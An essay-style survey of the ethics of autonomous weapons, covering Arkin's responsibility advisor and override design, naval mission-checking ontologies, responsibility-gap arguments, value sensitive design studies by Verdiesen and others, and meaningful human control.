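1. The operator enters a name, a military ID number and the date of his or her latest training. A server that stands in for the US military's information network verifies these details.
2. The operator picks a mission from a list that a commander has already approved, and can read its history or rehearse it in simulation.
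3. The software displays the mission's obligations to use force one at a time in plain English. The operator must tick a box for each one, and then sees news stories about similar cases, with the relevant law.
4. The software displays any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training, and the operator must accept each of these too.
5. The operator types his or her name to accept responsibility. The advisor passes the rules to the governor, and the mission can begin.

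In Arkin's design, operators review every obligation before each mission because only an obligation can justify a shot. They see only new prohibitions, since their training should have covered the rest. An officer with up-to-date training could therefore send a drone towards a town with two hospitals without a reminder of the rule on hospitals, though the governor would still apply it.

The full design went further than the prototype by calling for explanations of how the robot identifies combatants and decides what force is proportionate. Operators would also have to confirm that they had read ethicists' verdicts on similar past missions. The people who write the rules of engagement and those who translate them into code would accept responsibility for their own work.

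To test the prototype, an experimenter played an inexperienced user and tried to launch two missions. One was the cemetery case from Afghanistan, for which the advisor displayed both an obligation to fire on the targets and a prohibition on firing near cultural property. The other was based on a video in which an Apache helicopter fires on three insurgents who have a roadside bomb, killing two. Someone then instructs the pilot to kill the third, who is wounded. For a drone on a similar mission, the advisor displayed the operator's obligations towards prisoners of war.

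These tests show only that the right text appeared on the screen. Arkin and colleagues were still running experiments on whether users who receive the advice obey the law more often than those who do not. They may not, because people routinely tick boxes for software licences they have not read, and an officer in a hurry may treat twenty obligations the same way. The advice seems even less likely to help in the helicopter case, because the unlawful instruction came in the middle of the attack, long after any operator would have finished with the launch screens.

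### Overriding the governor

The advisor also manages overrides. The governor permits or blocks firing, and an override reverses that decision. The final setting is the "exclusive or" of the governor's permission and the override, so the robot can fire when exactly one of them is on.

| Governor's permission | Operator's override | Final setting |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | Cannot fire |
| Off | On | Can fire |
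| On | Off | Can fire |
| On | On | Cannot fire |

An operator can stop the robot from firing alone and at once. To make it fire against the governor's decision, two people must authorise the shot separately, ideally the operator and his or her immediate superior. The software shows each rule that the shot would break, with an explanation that can include the text of the law, and the operator must tick off each rule. It then logs the override and notifies US military lawyers as well as international authorities. Few armed forces seem likely to agree to notify international authorities.

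Arkin and colleagues based this override on Michael Walzer, a philosopher of war, who thought that leaders might have to break the rules when facing an "imminent catastrophe". They insisted that only people could make such a choice. But they also held that a robot should refuse unethical orders, and 59% of the participants in Arkin's survey thought an autonomous robot should have a right to do so. If two officers can cancel the refusal, it does little more than delay the order. The team conceded that it might be wise to leave this override out, so that the system could err only by not firing.

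The "exclusive or" is risky because the effect of an override depends on whether the governor is permitting fire at that moment. Suppose a drone is about to fire on a truck, and the operator switches on the override to stop it. A second later the drone detects an ambulance beside the truck, and the governor withdraws its permission. The permission is now off and the override is still on, so the drone can fire. The two-person rule would prevent this only if the software applied it whenever the governor changed its decision, not just when somebody pressed a button. A separate stop command that always prevents firing would be simpler and safer.

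### Orders that officers and robots can both read

The Naval Postgraduate School group started with underwater robots in the early 1990s. The top level of its first vehicle, Phoenix, decided what to do by logical reasoning, much as Bringsjord's robots do. Brutzman, Blais and Wu (2020) reported in *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* that Phoenix worked well at sea, but that the group learned from it that nobody can, in general, prove such reasoning correct for a given mission. For its next vehicle, Aries, the group used a chart of steps simple enough to test every possible outcome. The arms manufacturer Raytheon paid for the 2020 report and employed one of its authors.

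The naval group relies on testing, which Bringsjord and colleagues distrusted, but limits the number of cases to test. It writes each mission in the Autonomous Vehicle Command Language, a structured text format that both people and robots can read. A mission is a set of goals, each of which can end in success, failure or an "exception", meaning the robot is about to break one of the constraints on that goal. The orders specify what the robot does next after each outcome. A mission with five goals and no repeats has at most 3⁵ = 243 sequences of outcomes, and a computer can quickly run through them all. If a goal does repeat, the orders must include a time limit or some other condition that ends the loop.

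This tests the orders but not the robot's perception. If the robot follows the wrong ship and reports success, it will move on to the next goal, as the chart requires.

### A mission against pirates

*Ethical Control Mission Diagrams* (Brutzman and McGhee, 2019) charts a mission in which a robot protects a merchant ship from pirates in small boats. The robot travels to the area, finds the merchant ship and follows it from beyond the range of small arms. It then passes close enough to photograph the boats nearby, classifies each as friend, foe, neutral or unknown, and reports to its own ship. A person must confirm these classifications before anyone can authorise lethal force.

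Next, the robot warns the pirates by loudspeaker, siren, flashing light, smoke and radio, and watches how they respond. If they retreat, it resumes following the merchant ship. If they do not, officers can order more warnings or a warning shot. The robot attacks only with authorisation for lethal force, which must remain valid throughout the attack. The chart leaves open whether a robot low on ammunition will hold some in reserve or "fight to the finish". The 2020 report called this an ethical conundrum for the people and the robot together.

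Before launch, software translates the orders into an ontology, a formal vocabulary that defines terms such as "mission", "goal", "constraint" and "vehicle" and the permitted relations between them. *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2022) describes two relations used to check whether a vehicle is suitable for a mission. "canExecute" links a vehicle to a goal it can complete, and "canIdentify" links it to a constraint if it can recognise when that constraint is about to be violated. The vehicle is suitable only if it has a "canExecute" link to every goal and a "canIdentify" link to every constraint.

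Suppose a captain has two armed drones and orders that forbid attacking any boat that has not been identified as hostile. Drone A can photograph and classify boats at night. Drone B has the same gun, but its camera works only in daylight, so its file has no "canIdentify" link to this constraint for a night mission. The checker accepts the mission for drone A and rejects it for drone B. It would also reject the orders for either drone if they included a goal that the drone could never reach.

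This check is useful because an officer under pressure might well send whichever drone was nearest. But a person has to enter the links, and if drone A's manufacturer overstates what its night camera can do, the checker will still accept the mission. The 2022 paper acknowledged that the method assumes a robot can interpret its situation well enough to recognise when it is about to break a constraint, which is the same perception problem that Arkin and Bringsjord left to others. The school's project page, Naval Postgraduate School's *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (2017), gives a good reason for starting at sea, where telling friend from foe is much simpler than on land.

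The ontology language treats a missing fact as unknown rather than false. If the rule is that every mission has an approving officer and the file lists none, the software may infer that an unnamed officer has approved it, when a safety check should report an error. The language also allows two names to refer to the same thing. If a rule allows only one commander and the file lists Captain Lee and Captain Ortiz, the software may conclude that they are the same person. The group was exploring a different checking language to avoid such results.

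### What the group simulated

Brutzman and colleagues developed a rescue mission, "Sailor Overboard", further than their other missions. In it, a drone finds a sailor in the water and tracks him until he is rescued. They translated the orders into the ontology, ran queries that listed the branches from each goal, ran the mission's eight phases interactively, and simulated it in software that models how vehicles move. They had also written orders for the pirate mission and laid it out in the simulator. However, they still listed a demonstration of the whole method, including the ontology check, as future work for all their missions. Phoenix and Aries went to sea, but neither had ethical constraints in its software.

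The hardest mission involves deception. Enemy agents secretly board a hospital ship in harbour and attach devices that give off a warship's electronic signals. Under one version of the orders, a swarm of armed robots detects the signals, moves towards them and attacks the ship, which is a war crime. Under the other, the robots must first identify the ship and ask a person to confirm the counterattack. The person refuses, and the robots search for the intruders instead.

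The comparison shows why the order of steps matters, but the authors chose both endings. In the second version, the identification step recognises a friendly ship and the human at the "rapid-response" checkpoint makes the right decision. A real officer might have only a few seconds to decide and see the same false signals on the screen. The human check helps only if the officer has another source of information, such as a chart showing where the hospital ship is moored.

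### How a commander approves the orders

Commanders approve the orders only after the software has checked them. Brutzman and colleagues sensibly proposed that, before approving, officers consider whether their own team could carry out the same mission. An officer who cannot understand the orders should send them back. This is more demanding than ticking boxes because the officer must understand the whole plan, which a short chart makes possible.

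The group also wanted commanders to sign each order digitally and store it in a shared ledger that nobody could alter unnoticed. If an enemy captured a robot and used it to attack a neutral ship, the ledger would show that no commander had ordered the attack. It would also stop commanders from denying orders they had signed. The ledger was still a proposal in 2020.

### Sparrow's responsibility gap

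Signatures show who approved a mission, but they may not show who deserves blame when it goes wrong. In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that nobody deserves the blame if the weapon was fully autonomous.

1. A side can fight justly only if someone can fairly take the blame when its weapons kill people unlawfully.
2. When a fully autonomous weapon does this, the only candidates are its makers, the officer who sent it and the weapon itself.
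3. Blaming the makers is unfair if they warned users of its limits, because the weapon makes choices that they did not program and could not foresee.
4. Blaming the officer is unfair because he or she could neither control nor predict the choice.
5. Blaming the weapon makes no sense because nobody can punish a machine.
6. So nobody can fairly take the blame, and using the weapon is unjust.

The term "responsibility gap" comes from Andreas Matthias, who made a similar point in 2004 about any machine that learns. He reasoned that the operator of such a machine can no longer predict what it will do.

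Arkin and colleagues agreed that someone must be responsible, and they mainly disputed premise 4. Their robot follows rules that people can read and that never change during a mission. An officer who has reviewed those rules and typed his or her name knows what the robot will treat as a reason to fire. They added that armed forces already use weapons with some autonomy, such as cruise missiles and the Phalanx gun, which automatically shoots at missiles approaching a ship, and that few people think these unethical. They admitted that expecting the advisor to solve every problem of responsibility would be "naïve".

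The Phalanx comparison is weaker than it looks, because the gun responds to fast objects heading for the ship and its crew can predict what it will shoot at. Sparrow could accept the gun and still object to a robot that picks out fighters in a village. The reply that the rules are readable also applies to only part of Arkin's robot, because the officer cannot read the classifier that determines who counts as a civilian.

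In "Responsibility for Military Robots", a chapter in *Robot Ethics* (2012), Gert-Jan Lokhorst and Jeroen van den Hoven argue that an operator who has good reason to trust a robot can take responsibility for sending it. If that trust turns out to be misplaced, they hold the designers responsible for the flaw. This answers premise 3 well when the designers were careless, for example if they never tested the classifier on school buses. It is less convincing when the designers tested the robot thoroughly and told the buyer exactly how often it makes mistakes.

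In that case, somebody decided that the error rate was acceptable. Suppose a classifier wrongly labels 6 in every 100 targets and officers use it for 50 strikes. They should expect 50 × 0.06 = 3 strikes on the wrong people. No officer chose those three errors, but the official who approved the weapon knew that about three would occur. Sparrow's list omits this official, which makes premise 2 the weakest part of the argument. Nobody could foresee the individual mistake, so the responsibility gap is real there, but it is much smaller for the policy of accepting such mistakes.

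### Whether a typed name closes the gap

A recorded acceptance does at least establish who has to answer for the mission, which is a real benefit because investigators often struggle to determine this after a war crime. The law also sometimes holds people liable for harm they could not have prevented. Someone who keeps a tiger may be liable for the injuries it causes, however good the cage was, and a state could treat its officers the same way.

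Whether the officer deserves blame is a separate question, because consent to a risk usually counts only if people know the risk and are free to refuse it. The advisor, as Arkin and colleagues described it, displays rules and past cases but no error rates, so an officer could accept every obligation without learning that the classifier is wrong 6% of the time. Adding that figure would be easy, but ensuring the freedom to refuse would be harder. The officer's own commander has already approved the missions on the list, and a lieutenant who declines to type a name may damage his or her career. A fair system would have to record refusals and protect those who refuse.

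The public may also partly blame the machine, as Asaro feared. In Arkin's survey, participants held a soldier most responsible for the lethal errors of a robot under his or her direct control. For autonomous robots, 40% held the robot itself responsible to a significant or very significant extent.

### Software that recommends targets

The responsibility advisor and the naval checker give people reasons to change or stop a mission, while other military software recommends targets. A person still makes the final decision, but the software affects which decisions reach that person and how quickly. Target recommenders are useful to armies largely because they speed up attacks, which ethics advisors tend to slow down.

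Suppose software identifies a building as an enemy headquarters from an old image and recommends striking it. The building has since become a school. An officer sees only a summary and approves the strike, which kills the children inside.

An inquiry could not blame the software on that evidence alone, because old intelligence can also mislead people using paper maps. It would need to find out who checked the recommendation and whether anyone had warned that the image was out of date.

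A very fast campaign would be a better reason to suspect that the software contributed. A thousand strikes in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. If 50 officers shared the work equally, each would have 72 minutes per target, which might be enough for a careful check, but with only five officers that falls to about seven minutes. Officers might also have reviewed many of the targets before the campaign, so the rate alone could not show that anyone was rushed.

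Software of this kind is not an autonomous weapon if people approve each strike, so Sparrow's argument does not strictly apply. But premise 4 could still describe the officer's position. Someone who approves a target from a summary, with little time and no sign that the underlying image is years old, formally controls the strike but understands very little about it. If old data caused the error and the officer had no way to know it was old, the people who let the data go out of date and set the pace of the campaign would deserve more of the blame.

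The designs from Arkin and the naval group suggest some practical safeguards. Planners could require every strike to meet a constraint, such as having recent imagery of the site, and send any target that failed it back for review. A two-person override would record the names of officers who overrode a warning and send the warning to a lawyer, though it would not stop officers who were determined to ignore it. Neither safeguard needs advanced AI, but both take time, so a force trying to hit a thousand targets in a day might switch them off.

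### AI legal and ethical advisers

Additional Protocol I requires states to make legal advisers available to military commanders when necessary. Few armed forces have enough lawyers to examine a thousand strikes a day closely, which is probably the best argument for giving commanders an AI adviser. A language model could prompt a commander to check when the image was taken, compare the coordinates with a list of schools and explain which rule might apply. It could also be used during a mission. In the Apache case, it could have displayed an objection to the instruction to kill the wounded man within seconds of receiving it, a function Arkin's launch screens lacked.

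The Naval Postgraduate School project aims to keep moral and legal authority with human commanders, and its researchers have been wary of using AI to help define missions. Brutzman and colleagues argued in 2020 that AI reasoning was too unpredictable for this, and that operators could not realistically take responsibility for its results. Language models have improved a lot since then, but the objection about responsibility does not depend only on how capable they are. As a compromise, a model could draft the orders and point out legal problems, the ontology software could check the draft, and an officer could sign it. The officer would still have to understand the plan, and might find that harder without having helped write it.

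An AI adviser would also need its own sources of information. If it received the same outdated record as the targeting software, it could give a well-argued opinion that a school was a lawful military target. Using one model both to recommend targets and to advise on their legality would increase the risk, because a single misreading could produce both the recommendation and its legal approval. A human lawyer can telephone someone who has seen the building, and an AI adviser would need an equivalent, such as the authority to order a new image before giving an opinion.

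Good advice makes it fairer to blame an officer who ignores it, but an officer who attacks a target that an adviser wrongly approved has a better excuse than one who never asked. An inquiry can question a human lawyer who gave bad advice and punish negligence. If the advice comes from a model, the state would have to name someone responsible for it before commanders start to rely on it.

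## Turning values into design requirements

Before a weapon is sent on a mission, engineers have already decided what it can detect, what it records and whether anyone can call it back. Value sensitive design is a method for raising moral questions while those decisions are still open. Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn developed it for computer systems in the early 1990s, and several researchers have since proposed using it for autonomous weapons. Boshuijzen-van Burken (2023) wrote a primer on that proposal.

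The method assumes that technology is not morally neutral, contrary to the slogan that guns don't kill people, people do. Boshuijzen-van Burken illustrates this with safety catches. On an M16 rifle, the soldier must move a lever off its safe position before firing. A Glock pistol has its safety in the trigger, so pulling the trigger releases it. Both designs prevent accidental shots, but the Glock can be fired slightly sooner. That may help the person holding the gun and harm the person in front of it, so the choice of catch affects whose safety comes first.

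An autonomous weapon involves many more of these choices. If engineers lower the certainty required to label an object a rifle, the weapon will miss fewer attackers but fire on more farmers carrying spades. Even battery life matters, because a drone nearly out of power cannot circle for a second look. Programming the law of war into a weapon, as Arkin did, therefore covers only some of the weapon's morally important features.

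### Conceptual, empirical and technical work

In the conceptual investigation, designers work out whom the technology will affect and which values are at stake. They define a value loosely, as something that people consider important in life. Friedman and Kahn's list includes human welfare, privacy, accountability, courtesy and calmness, though the last two are more relevant to office software than to missiles. Designers also have to decide whose values count and whether some values override others.

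The empirical investigation uses interviews, surveys and observation to find out what the affected people think and do, including how they trade one value against another and whether they can use the product at all. A web browser that asks permission for every cookie respects informed consent, but is so annoying that few people would put up with it. The tick boxes in Arkin's responsibility advisor could fail in the same way.

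In the technical investigation, designers study how particular features serve or harm the values, and then change them accordingly. Boshuijzen-van Burken's example is the virtual background in the video software Zoom, which serves equality by letting people hide a room that reveals their income. Despite this good intention at the conceptual stage, a bad technical threshold meant that the software had trouble separating darker faces from the background, and sometimes hid everything except the eyes or teeth.

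Designers are supposed to repeat all three investigations throughout development because of a problem that David Collingridge described in 1980. A design is cheap to change early on, when nobody knows what harm it will do, but expensive or impossible to change by the time people find out. Repeating the investigations gives designers a chance to learn about the harm while they can still change the design.

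### Stakeholders on the other side

Friedman and her colleagues distinguish direct stakeholders, who interact with a technology, from indirect stakeholders, who do not use it but are affected by its use. Designers often forget indirect stakeholders. Pedestrians, for example, are indirect stakeholders in electric cars, and governments began requiring artificial engine noise because people could not hear the cars coming.

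For an autonomous weapon, the direct stakeholders include the soldiers who launch it. In an essay for the Dutch journal *Militaire Spectator*, Verdiesen, then a major in the Royal Netherlands Army, also counted among them the defence ministry and the government, which pay for the weapon and decide to send it. Verdiesen listed residents of conflict areas, the general public, engineers, campaign groups and the United Nations as indirect stakeholders.

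Verdiesen imagined an armed drone guarding a food convoy on its way to a refugee camp. The drone spots a speeding car carrying four people and what look like large weapons, recognises the driver as a known insurgent and kills everyone inside. Soldiers in the convoy would probably think of their security, while politicians would probably think of their responsibility. Local residents, who might be related to the dead, would care about human life and want someone to account for the attack, especially if they believed the car was just driving past. Verdiesen inferred these reactions without asking anyone, but they show why a designer who consulted only the convoy would get a one-sided list of values.

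Consulting the residents is much harder than consulting pedestrians. A ministry may not know where it will fight in ten years, and people living under an enemy government could be punished for answering its questions. Designers could instead talk to refugees, survivors of earlier drone campaigns or aid workers. They would know things that engineers do not, but the civilians in the next war would not have chosen them as representatives.

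Enemy soldiers are also stakeholders by the ordinary definition, since few people are more affected by a weapon than its targets. An army will not accept their interest in the weapon failing, but it should accept their interest in being able to surrender. A designer who left them out might never ask how a soldier can surrender to a drone that has no loudspeaker and nobody watching its camera.

*Comprehensive Human Oversight over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Verdiesen, 2024), a Delft University of Technology dissertation, skipped the full stakeholder analysis and concentrated on the military, policymakers, industry and non-governmental organisations, leaving out the residents.

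### From accountability to a log

Engineers cannot build a system from a list of values alone, so the philosopher Ibo van de Poel proposed a value hierarchy, with values at the top, norms in the middle and design requirements at the bottom. Designers first translate a value into norms, which must be an appropriate and sufficient response to it. They then translate each norm into requirements specific enough to build and test. People can disagree about each step because none is a logical deduction, and the hierarchy is mainly useful for showing where they disagree.

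Suppose the value is accountability, and the designers choose the norm that investigators must be able to reconstruct every engagement. The requirements for the weapon's log might then be as follows:

- Store the sensor data from the minute before each shot, so that investigators know what the weapon could have detected.
- Store the label and certainty for each person in view.
- Store the exact version of the software, so that engineers can rerun the decision on the same data.
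- Store the rules in force and the name of the officer who activated the weapon.
- Transmit the record before impact, because a missile destroys its own memory.

The second requirement has to apply to each person separately, as one of Verdiesen's examples shows. A drone may fire on a group only if it has identified them as enemies with at least 99% confidence. It finds three people behind a rock and identifies two with 100% confidence and one with 97%. The average is (97 + 100 + 100) / 3 = 99, so the drone fires. A later review shows that the software applied the limit to the group's average, although one person was below it. The problem gets worse in larger groups, since nine people at 100% can offset a tenth at 90%.

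Applying the limit to each person would fix the error in the example but would not give 99% certainty that everyone in the group is an enemy. If the confidence figures are accurate and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of three people, each identified with 99% confidence, is not an enemy is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. Somebody has to decide whether the norm applies to each person or to the whole group, and an engineer could easily make that decision without noticing.

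Verdiesen's hierarchy translates accountability into two norms, transparency of decision-making and insight into the algorithm. The weapon would display its decision tree, its sensor images and estimates of the collateral damage from different attacks. It would also show its algorithm in readable form and let an independent body, such as a UN war tribunal, download any changes the algorithm had made through learning. The images and damage estimates would be useful evidence. The decision tree is more dated, because a modern neural network does not have one, and a tribunal could learn almost nothing from a printout of the network's numerical weights. It is more promising to rerun the software on edited images. Investigators could, for example, remove the spade from a farmer's hands in the image and see whether the weapon would still have fired.

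The log also fails van de Poel's test of sufficiency. Accountability requires someone to explain events to an institution that can ask questions and impose consequences. A ministry could meet all five requirements and still keep the log secret. The designers would need a second norm, that someone outside the chain of command can read the log, which engineers cannot guarantee through the missile's design.

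### What Dutch soldiers and civilians feared

Verdiesen, Santoni De Sio and Dignum (2019) studied which values people connect with these weapons in *Moral Values Related to Autonomous Weapon Systems*. They ran two randomised experiments, one with personnel of the Dutch armed forces and one with civilians. From the literature, a short online survey and expert interviews, they compiled a list of nine values: blame, trust, harm, human dignity, confidence, expectations, support, fairness and anxiety. Participants read about a vehicle approaching a supply convoy at high speed, and the researchers compared their views of autonomous weapons with their views of human-operated drones. They randomised the order of the scenarios and questions.

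Both groups were more anxious about the autonomous weapon, had less trust and confidence in it, and supported it less. They also thought it showed less respect for the dignity of human life. Participants attributed more agency (the capacity to think and plan) to the autonomous weapon, a result that bears on Asaro's worry about blame.

The samples were small and unrepresentative, and according to Verdiesen's dissertation, the civilians also worked at the Dutch defence ministry. Agreement between the two groups is therefore weaker evidence of common ground than it seems. Boshuijzen-van Burken points out that some items on the list are not really values, and that the story was not neutral. A car racing out from behind a mountain range may remind soldiers who have served abroad of real danger, while most Dutch civilians have never seen anything like it. That would distort a comparison between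 soldiers and civilians, but it matters less for the main finding, which compares two weapons within each group.

### Twelve experts and six options

In *Value elicitation on a scenario of autonomous weapon system deployment*, Verdiesen and Dignum (2023) asked experts to rank six options for what an armed drone should do when it detects people behind a rock, about 300 metres from soldiers who are clearing a road of bombs. After an online discussion of the values involved, the experts ranked the options again. Of 33 people invited, 14 took part and 12 gave usable answers. Of those 12, a third were researchers, a quarter worked at the Dutch defence ministry and only one came from a non-governmental organisation.

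| What the drone does | Rank before discussion | Rank after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises weapons and only warns the soldiers | 1 | 1 |
| Recognises weapons and asks permission to fire | 2 | 2 |
| Recognises enemy faces with 99% confidence and asks permission to fire | 3 | 3 |
| Recognises weapons and fires | 4 | 5 |
| Recognises enemy faces with 99% confidence and fires | 5 | 4 |
| None of these is acceptable | 6 | 6 |

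Verdiesen concluded that discussing values changes how acceptable people find the options, but the evidence for this is weak. Two adjacent options swapped places, most participants said they had not meant to change their order, and no comparison group ranked the options twice without a discussion. A more informative result is that, in both rounds, the experts preferred every option that left the decision to fire with a person over the two that did not.

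Participants in the discussion interpreted the same requirement differently. To the military participants, 99% confidence made the drone sound more reliable, but a computer vision expert thought it was too uncertain. Another participant disliked the recognition software altogether because of its "big brother" quality. A designer who had only counted votes for "reliability" would have missed these differences, which is a good argument for having such people discuss requirements together.

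### Nine places to exercise control

Verdiesen's main proposal is a framework for human oversight that divides control by level and by time. The governance level covers institutions that supervise the use of force, the middle level covers the people who operate the weapon, and the technical level covers the weapon itself. Verdiesen then filled in the framework with the instruments that the Dutch armed forces already use.

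| Level | Before use | During use | After use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Mission mandate from the UN or NATO | Targeting process | Post-mission review |
| Operators | Rules of engagement | Forward air controller | After-action report |
| Technical | Weapon control status | Guidance system, if the weapon has one | Battle damage assessment |

The gaps are in the middle column. A forward air controller directs strikes from near the target, but under the definition Verdiesen uses, nobody can stop an autonomous weapon's attack after launch. The military runs the targeting process as a planning cycle, and no independent institution monitors it. Even the reviews afterwards do not always lead to changes. The UN or NATO writes the mandate while a national government conducts the review, so the lessons often do not reach the next mandate.

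To fill the gaps, Verdiesen borrowed the Glass Box approach, which monitors a system's inputs and outputs without looking inside it. Before a mission, people turn values into norms and norms into checks. They then compare the weapon's behaviour with the checks and review any violations to inform the next mission. An officer therefore does not need to understand a neural network to see that a drone flew where it should not have.

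The demonstration was a computer simulation of the paperwork before and after a flight. The drone had to stay inside its area of operation, keep out of a restricted zone and avoid an area of electronic interference. Any violation went into the debriefing report. The drone was unarmed because some researchers were not comfortable working on a weapon.

A map and a position record are enough to check all three rules. Checking whether the people a drone killed were combatants would take much better evidence, some of which the strike might have destroyed. The simulation also assumed that nobody could communicate with the drone in flight, so it added nothing to the middle column. Learning of a violation afterwards may be good enough for a surveillance drone, but an armed drone may already have killed civilians by then. The values that the experts had discussed never became requirements. Verdiesen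 acknowledged that the simulation took its norms from existing military rules and that the framework still needed rigorous validation.

### Secret weapons and slow purchases

The link between discussion and design is often missing. Boshuijzen-van Burken found few published accounts of anyone completing all three investigations for any technology, and none for autonomous systems. Engineers may have done so without writing academic papers about it. But as of 2023, the argument for using the method on weapons was based on its promise and on partial trials.

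Secrecy is probably the most serious practical obstacle. The technical investigation requires people to examine real features, many of which armed forces classify. Boshuijzen-van Burken suggests discussing hypothetical weapons, or meeting stakeholder groups separately so that classified information does not pass between them. Both would allow some consultation, but people who approve a hypothetical drone have not approved the real one, and a campaigner who meets separately cannot question the engineer who set the threshold. A ministry could go further by giving a few outside critics security clearance, or by publishing error rates but not the design.

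Military purchasing also makes repetition difficult, because it is so slow that the person who did the conceptual work may have moved to another job by the time a prototype exists. The debate is so polarised that officers and campaigners may avoid meeting for fear of how others will label them. A narrow definition of an autonomous weapon can also exclude the people affected by systems that fall just outside it. Boshuijzen-van Burken would have participants discuss a system's particular features instead.

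Designers can still learn about people's values from the public debate about autonomous weapons, from social media and from the AI principles that NATO and several governments have published, all without disclosing classified designs. Boshuijzen-van Burken describes strong opponents, quieter supporters and an almost silent majority, so the debate is likely to over-represent opponents.

### When the values conflict

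Suppose the designers of the log discover that transmitting it reveals the drone's position. Sending the record would serve accountability but could endanger the soldiers nearby. The method reveals this conflict but has no rule for settling it. Asking stakeholders to rank the two values doesn't settle it either, because soldiers and residents may rank them differently, and somebody must then decide how much each group's ranking counts.

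Jeroen van den Hoven and colleagues are more hopeful about such conflicts, which they call "moral overload". They think that having too many obligations can push engineers to invent something that satisfies them all. This might work for the log, since the drone could send an encrypted record in a very short burst or drop a recorder before the attack. It is harder to imagine an invention that removes the conflict over the certainty needed to fire. Better sensors reduce both kinds of error, but at any given sensor quality, a stricter limit protects people the drone might mistake for fighters and leaves more real attackers free to shoot.

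States can also agree on a value and design different systems to meet it. One government may think accountability requires a log that a foreign court can read, while another is satisfied with a report to the commander who ordered the strike. Even Australia, Britain and the United States differ in how they train soldiers to use force and in their legal tests for new weapons. A weapon's buyers may also change its settings, whatever values its designers had in mind.

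Verdiesen replies that countries with very different histories have formally accepted some values, such as the protection of civilians, through international law. That is a fair answer to the claim that there is no common ground. But this agreement covers the values at the top of the hierarchy, and a weapon's behaviour depends on the design requirements at the bottom. To compare what two countries had built, outsiders would need precise shared standards and access to weapons under development, and states are unlikely to grant that access.

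### What people value and what is right

A survey can show that people are anxious about autonomous weapons, but not that they ought to be. If most of a country's citizens cared little about civilians on the other side, a designer who followed an accurate survey of their views would build a more dangerous weapon. Naomi Jacobs and Alina Huldtgren have argued that value sensitive design therefore needs an explicit ethical commitment. Without one, designers cannot distinguish moral values from mere preferences, and a majority can get what it wants at a minority's expense.

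Defenders can answer that the method was never meant to decide moral questions by vote. Friedman and her co-author David Hendry treat justice as one of a few objective values in every project, and a military designer can treat the law of war as a minimum that may not be lowered because of survey results. This seems right, but it means that the moral standard comes from philosophy or law, as it does for Arkin's governor, and that consultation helps designers apply the standard and notice people they have overlooked.

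Public opinion may still have some legal weight. Under the Martens clause, first included in an 1899 treaty, the "dictates of public conscience" protect people in war where no specific rule does. Some opponents of autonomous weapons cite public hostility as evidence that the weapons violate the clause. But surveys do not settle whose conscience counts. The researcher Seth Baum similarly argues that the designers of any AI meant to follow society's ethical views must first choose whose views to include, how to measure them and how to combine them, and cannot leave those choices to the AI.

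### Consultation as publicity

A careful design process might also make people accept a weapon that nobody should build. Some of the method's supporters say that acceptance is one of their aims. Steven Umbrello and colleagues suggested that value sensitive design could make lethal autonomous weapons more socially acceptable. Umbrello proposed consulting mainly the military, but Boshuijzen-van Burken objects that society is more likely to accept a weapon that reflects society's values, and concludes that the method can win public support if designers choose stakeholders carefully and inclusively.

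UNSW Canberra's *Shaping technology around the human experience*, which advertises the university's work on value sensitive design for defence, is blunter, listing "limiting negative PR" as a goal alongside aligning technology with the values of society. The university names the Australian and US defence departments as partners and mentions a multi-million-dollar programme to embed ethics and law in future autonomous weapons. It also describes its method as "proven to yield better design outcomes", which is hard to reconcile with Boshuijzen-van Burken's failure to find one complete published application to an autonomous system.

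This does not make the research dishonest. Armed forces are the obvious funders of work on safer weapons. Boshuijzen-van Burken, whose research had Australian government funding through a defence research centre, is frank about the method's weaknesses. The primer also states its starting assumption that using weapons is not wrong in itself if the weapons promote justice and a state uses them lawfully. Anyone who accepts this can reasonably say that a weapon with a good log and a cautious threshold is better than the same weapon without them.

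People who think no machine should decide to kill reject value-sensitive design for autonomous weapons, and inviting them to discuss thresholds does not answer their objection. The experts in the Delft study could at least choose "none of these is acceptable". That option came last, but most of the experts worked in or near the field. A ministry could show that its consultation was more than publicity by announcing, before spending much money, which findings would make it cancel the weapon.

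## Designing around commanders and operators

User-centred design starts from the people who will operate a product. Designers watch them work, build a prototype, see where operators make mistakes with it and revise it until the mistakes stop. For a weapon, designers find out what operators must see, understand and be able to stop, often within seconds.

User-centred design aims to make equipment work for the person at the controls. Value sensitive design also involves studying users, but it takes into account everyone the weapon affects, including the villager underneath the drone. The narrower aim of user-centred design suits faults like the one in Arkin's override, where the same switch could either stop the robot from firing or let it fire. A short test with a few tired operators would probably expose that fault. But a drone that is easy to use is also easy to use for an unlawful attack,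 so designers need to work out what the operator's control is for.

The usual answer is meaningful human control, which requires that a weapon's behaviour respond to human reasons and be traceable to a responsible human. The British campaign group Article 36 brought the idea into diplomacy. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, based it on two premises. The first is that people broadly find it unacceptable for a machine to use force with no human control at all. The second is that someone who presses "fire" because a computer signals them to, without understanding the situation, does not really control the weapon. Adding a button is therefore not enough to give an operator meaningful control.

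### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) defined such control by two conditions. They adapted a theory of responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with a severe phobia of open spaces may see a good reason to go out and help a stranger and still be unable to go. We excuse that person because the process does not respond to the reason. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended the theory by treating the weapon as part of the process through which a commander acts.

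Their first condition, tracking, requires the whole system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. The system must respond correctly to the facts as they are and as they could have been, an idea they took from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Their example is an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without a mistake, but did so by detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, a weapon that learned to recognise missile launchers from pictures taken in the desert might be responding to the sand instead of the launchers.

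The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may hold them responsible for those effects. A drunk driver is responsible for a crash because they chose earlier to drink, and an officer can likewise be responsible for an attack that happens hours after launch.

Tracing can fail even when everyone means well. Suppose the programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that only the commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. No one both understands the weapon and accepts responsibility for its use, so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that there is a responsibility gap.

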